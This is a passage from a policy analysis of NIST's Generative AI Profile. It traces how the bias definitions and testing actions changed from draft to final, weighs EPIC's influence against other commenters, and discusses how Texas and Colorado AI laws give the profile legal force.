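NIST rewrote the definition. Holistic AI's copy of the draft entry begins with the difficulty of controlling toxic speech, then covers weaker performance for some groups and languages. The final definition begins with the amplification of "historical, societal, and systemic biases" and includes the word "discrimination", which does not appear in Holistic AI's copy. NIST moved hateful content to the category on dangerous and violent material.

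In Section 2.6, NIST gives the example of image models that show too few women, racial minorities and people with disabilities in pictures of chief executives or judges. It warns that some groups could be worse off than if nobody had used generative AI. In a footnote to the definitions, NIST explains that it chose such examples because people disagree about when a gap between groups counts as a harm.

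That choice leaves out some difficult cases. A chatbot might cut the time it takes to fill in a benefits form from an hour to 10 minutes for English speakers, but only to 40 minutes for Spanish speakers. Both groups would gain, so the case would not meet the footnote's test for an unambiguous harm. Many civil rights advocates would still object to the gap, especially if the benefits office then closed its help desk.

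The testing actions are detailed, even after the cuts that Tech Policy Press criticised. MS-2.11-002 covers performance across demographic groups, field tests with members of those groups, and prompts such as "leader" or "bad guys" that may produce stereotypes. It also names standard fairness metrics for decisions that rely on generative AI, including demographic parity and equalized odds.

Demographic parity and equalized odds can give conflicting results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women would repay it. A model that approves exactly those 80 people fails demographic parity because it approves 50% of the men and 30% of the women. It satisfies equalized odds because, in both groups, it approves everyone who would repay and nobody who wouldn't. NIST lets organisations choose between metrics and sets no threshold for an acceptable gap.

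In GV-1.3-001, NIST also suggests considering "harm to fundamental rights" and any greater effect on some groups than on others when sorting systems into levels of risk. The link from testing to decisions is weaker. GV-1.3-002 covers setting minimum standards that a system must meet before deployment, and GV-1.3-007 covers planning to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Both are worded broadly enough to include bias, but neither has the tag for it, so a team that works from the tags could run every fairness test and still miss these two actions when a system fails.

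Civil rights law gets even less attention. In Holistic AI's copy of the draft, the action about complying with the law has only privacy and intellectual property tags. NIST added a bias tag in the final version, GV-1.1-001, but still named no civil rights law. The phrase "civil rights" occurs only once in the profile, in the stray tag on GV-1.4-002. That action covers policies against illegal uses and does not mention discrimination.

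## Did EPIC's comments change the profile, and what force has it had?

There is no clear evidence that EPIC's comments changed the profile, though they may have led NIST to mention extortion. There is clearer evidence of influence from a software trade association and another public interest group. The profile is still voluntary, but in Texas a company that follows it can now cite that as part of a legal defence, which is close to what EPIC had feared.

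### Looking for EPIC's influence

A change from the draft is good evidence of EPIC's influence only if EPIC asked for it and nobody else did. NIST does not appear to have published a response to the comments that would show whether EPIC's led to any changes. It lists the commenters without explaining which suggestions it accepted, and the final profile acknowledges public comments only in general terms.

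The table applies the test to five differences that might seem to favour EPIC. The two other submissions that matter most here are from SIIA, the software trade association, and Hugging Face (2024), a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

| Feature of the final profile | Missing from the draft? | Did EPIC ask for it? | Did others ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each risk mapped to the traits of trustworthy AI | Probably | Yes, in general terms | Yes, SIIA |
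| Discussion of model collapse | Probably not | Yes, but as a separate category | Hugging Face raised a related worry about models that learn from false content |
| Privacy definition that covers unauthorised "use" of data | Yes, judging by Holistic AI's copy | Roughly, through purpose limitation | Yes, Hugging Face wanted limits on use |
| Environmental definition that covers operating a model as well as training it | Yes, judging by Holistic AI's copy | No, it asked about location | Yes, Hugging Face |
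| References to extortion | Probably | Yes | Unclear |

The references to extortion come closest to being traceable to EPIC's comments. But Tennessee's attorney general, joined by 13 other states, and an industry working group on abuse of messaging services also commented. Both routinely deal with fraud, so either could easily have made the same point.

The draft may already have covered model collapse. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2024), a Washington technology policy group's response to the draft, lists "model collapse" among the key risks of generative AI. Garcia may have taken the term from the draft. If so, EPIC's June comments can't explain the passage.

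The test is strict and could miss some influence. EPIC's February comments had already covered model collapse and data minimization. EPIC (2024) said at the time that it wanted more guidance on transparency, accountability and data controls. Some of this material may have reached the draft, so it would not show up as a later change. NIST may also have acted on a suggestion because several groups made it, in which case EPIC deserves some of the credit.

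### What the other commenters wanted

SIIA's submission matches the final text more specifically. SIIA asked NIST to consider differences between generative AI systems, such as their architecture, training mechanism, training libraries and applications. It also discussed how openly a developer shares a model and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In Section 2 of the final profile, NIST says organisations may tailor how they measure risk to a system's characteristics, such as its architecture, "training mechanisms and libraries", levels of access, availability of weights, and applications. SIIA is unlikely to have asked for this if the draft already contained it, and the similar wording makes coincidence less likely.

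SIIA also objected to the draft's "foundational" label. It counted more than 315 actions with that label and argued that they could not all be necessary for every system, especially at small companies. NIST dropped the label. BSA, another software trade association, shared SIIA's doubts about the draft's recommendations on independent audits.

Public Knowledge got a change that went against EPIC's wishes. Garcia asked NIST to remove or revise a passage on intellectual property because readers might think it implied a right to payment for the use of journalism, and the final version omits it. Garcia argued more broadly that companies already have strong reasons to worry about copyright, since infringement can lead to fairly predictable damages. If they worry too much, they may train on a narrower range of material and end up with more biased models. This is a reasonable objection to longer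 guidance on infringement, but it doesn't address EPIC's concern about platforms that legally sell their users' work, because the creator then has nobody to sue.

EPIC had more support on data minimization. Hugging Face asked NIST either to highlight the principle in an existing action or to write a separate one, covering how developers use data as well as what they collect. It cited research showing that models are more likely to memorize and leak text that appears repeatedly in their training data. Unlike EPIC, it acknowledged that developers would have to balance privacy against a model's performance. Public Knowledge's main privacy concern was that records of where content came from could expose sensitive information about users.

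BSA (2024) asked NIST to "enable full legal use of data" for training, including personal and copyrighted data. The final profile is closer to BSA's position because NIST's test for sensitive data is whether its use is legal, not whether it is necessary. This doesn't prove that BSA persuaded NIST, which could have reached the same result by keeping the draft's approach. But NIST did not add data minimization even though a company that works with training data every day had requested it.

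### Present harms or catastrophic risks?

EPIC told NIST that many developers neglect present harms "in favor of nebulous, potential existential threats". To support this, it cited an essay in the magazine *Noema*, not evidence about how companies divide their money or staff. Several other submitters, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Conjecture and the Future of Life Institute, take those threats seriously.

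NIST had received an argument for that concern before it wrote the profile. In a submission on the AI RMF, Englander (2021) argued that an advanced system might achieve the goal its developers set in a way they never wanted, and they might not find out until it was too late. Englander also complained that governments rarely discussed such risks seriously and that decision makers often dismissed them as science fiction.

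EPIC and Englander could both be right, because EPIC was complaining about companies and Englander about governments. They would disagree more about how much evidence NIST should require. NIST's rule of leaving out speculative risks from future systems suits EPIC but would not satisfy Englander, since waiting for evidence is a poor strategy if the first clear evidence is an irreversible disaster. However, EPIC wanted specific actions, which are hard to write for a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

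NIST did not apply its rule very strictly. Its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons begins with what generative AI may do "in the future", and NIST accepts that some of the capabilities described don't exist yet. For biological threats, NIST relied on studies in which language models gave little help beyond an ordinary web search. Hugging Face agreed with those studies. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post, *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, said the draft was far too relaxed about these weapons. By 2026 the evidence was more worrying but still mixed. In February, Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to novices' success at core laboratory tasks. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, however, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's risk threshold for non-novel chemical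 and biological weapons.

### A defence in Texas

Because the profile is voluntary, NIST could provide few of the incentives and little of the accountability that EPIC wanted. The profile's force therefore depends largely on how legislators, courts and customers use it.

Texas has given the profile a small legal role through HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The relevant chapter, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), bans a fairly short list of practices. Companies may not, for example, develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally encourages suicide or crime. Only the attorney general can sue, and penalties range from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court finds cannot be cured.

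Section 552.105(e) protects a defendant who discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from another person, such as a developer or deployer
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI

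Following the profile is therefore not enough, because the company must also find the violation through its own review. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* leaves out that condition and describes substantial compliance with the AI RMF or a similar standard as a safe harbour by itself. A company that relied on this summary could wrongly think it had a defence.

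Suppose an employee of a letting company sets up its chatbot to discourage applicants of a particular religion, and the company discovers this in an internal review. The attorney general might argue that the company had never tested the chatbot with different demographic groups, as NIST suggests in MS-2.11-002. The company could reply that this was only a suggestion and that it had followed most of the other 200. The chapter does not define substantial compliance, and NIST sets no pass mark. The draft's foundational actions would have given the attorney general a list of minimum steps to cite, although 315 was too many for a small letting company.

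EPIC had predicted this kind of problem. A company could use vague guidance to resist enforcement, and Section 552.105(e) does not itself require the company to have fixed the violation it found. But a company can get this protection without following any framework if it finds the violation through its own testing. It can also avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice, documenting how it did so and changing its policies where necessary. Vague wording in the profile therefore matters mainly when a company has missed that deadline or can't cure the violation.

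The defence also gives companies a reason to follow NIST's guidance and look for their own mistakes, as EPIC wanted. The incentive would be better if Texas required companies to take particular steps, such as testing for discrimination and promptly fixing what they find. As things stand, a court will have to decide how much of the voluntary profile a company must follow to use the defence, a question NIST did not write it to answer.

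### No similar defence in Colorado

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law does not appear to have anything similar. According to Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, the 2024 law included an affirmative defence, which a company has to prove. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before the earlier law had taken effect. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation, but not if they break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

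The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets out duties for companies whose automated systems materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or credit. Companies must disclose when they use such a system, explain adverse decisions within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. These duties don't refer to NIST or any risk management framework. The law doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody intends it for such decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them.

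The replacement gives companies less reason to consult the profile. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains that the legislature removed the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. NIST's advice would have been most useful for meeting those duties. Colorado has avoided the problem of a vague defence but has also removed much of the accountability that EPIC wanted.

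### The profile since January 2025

After President Trump revoked the executive order behind the profile, Texas legislators still named the profile in their 2025 law.

A bigger threat to the profile's content came on 23 July 2025, when the White House instructed NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. In August 2026, NIST still described the revised framework as "in progress" on its website. The instruction does not mention the profile, but the profile's actions follow the framework's numbering, so revising the framework could well lead NIST to revise the profile too.

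Applying the same instruction to the profile would affect several of EPIC's requests. The information integrity category would be the most exposed, because NIST defines it partly through misinformation and disinformation. NIST kept confabulation separate from that category, against EPIC's advice, and this may make the guidance on chatbots' factual errors easier to preserve. EPIC's request for more on election manipulation would also be harder to meet. NIST could remove references to carbon emissions but keep the action on measuring water use, which matters more to a town beside a data centre. EPIC's requests on data minimization, extortion and creators' income don't depend on the three subjects, so NIST would have no reason to reject them under the instruction.

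In Texas, changes to the profile would take legal effect immediately, because the defence refers to its "most recent version". If NIST deleted the actions on disinformation, a company could ignore them and still comply, even though the Texas legislature hadn't voted on the change. The practical difference might be small, however, because companies can already choose another recognised framework.

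EPIC has continued to file comments with NIST and now emphasizes civil rights more than it did in June 2024. In September 2024, EPIC (2024) commented on draft guidance about the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. It objected to excluding bias and other social harms from the scope of misuse, and asked for stronger privacy protections for consumers.

On 31 March 2026, EPIC and 17 other organisations commented on NIST's draft guidance for automated benchmarks, which are standard tests of language models (EPIC, 2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance, which had also commented on the profile, led the submission. The groups asked for explicit civil rights requirements and for separate benchmarks in areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice. They wanted the tests to detect both unequal treatment and unequal outcomes. A lender that followed such guidance would have to test its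 model on loan decisions rather than rely on a good score in a general test of language or reasoning.
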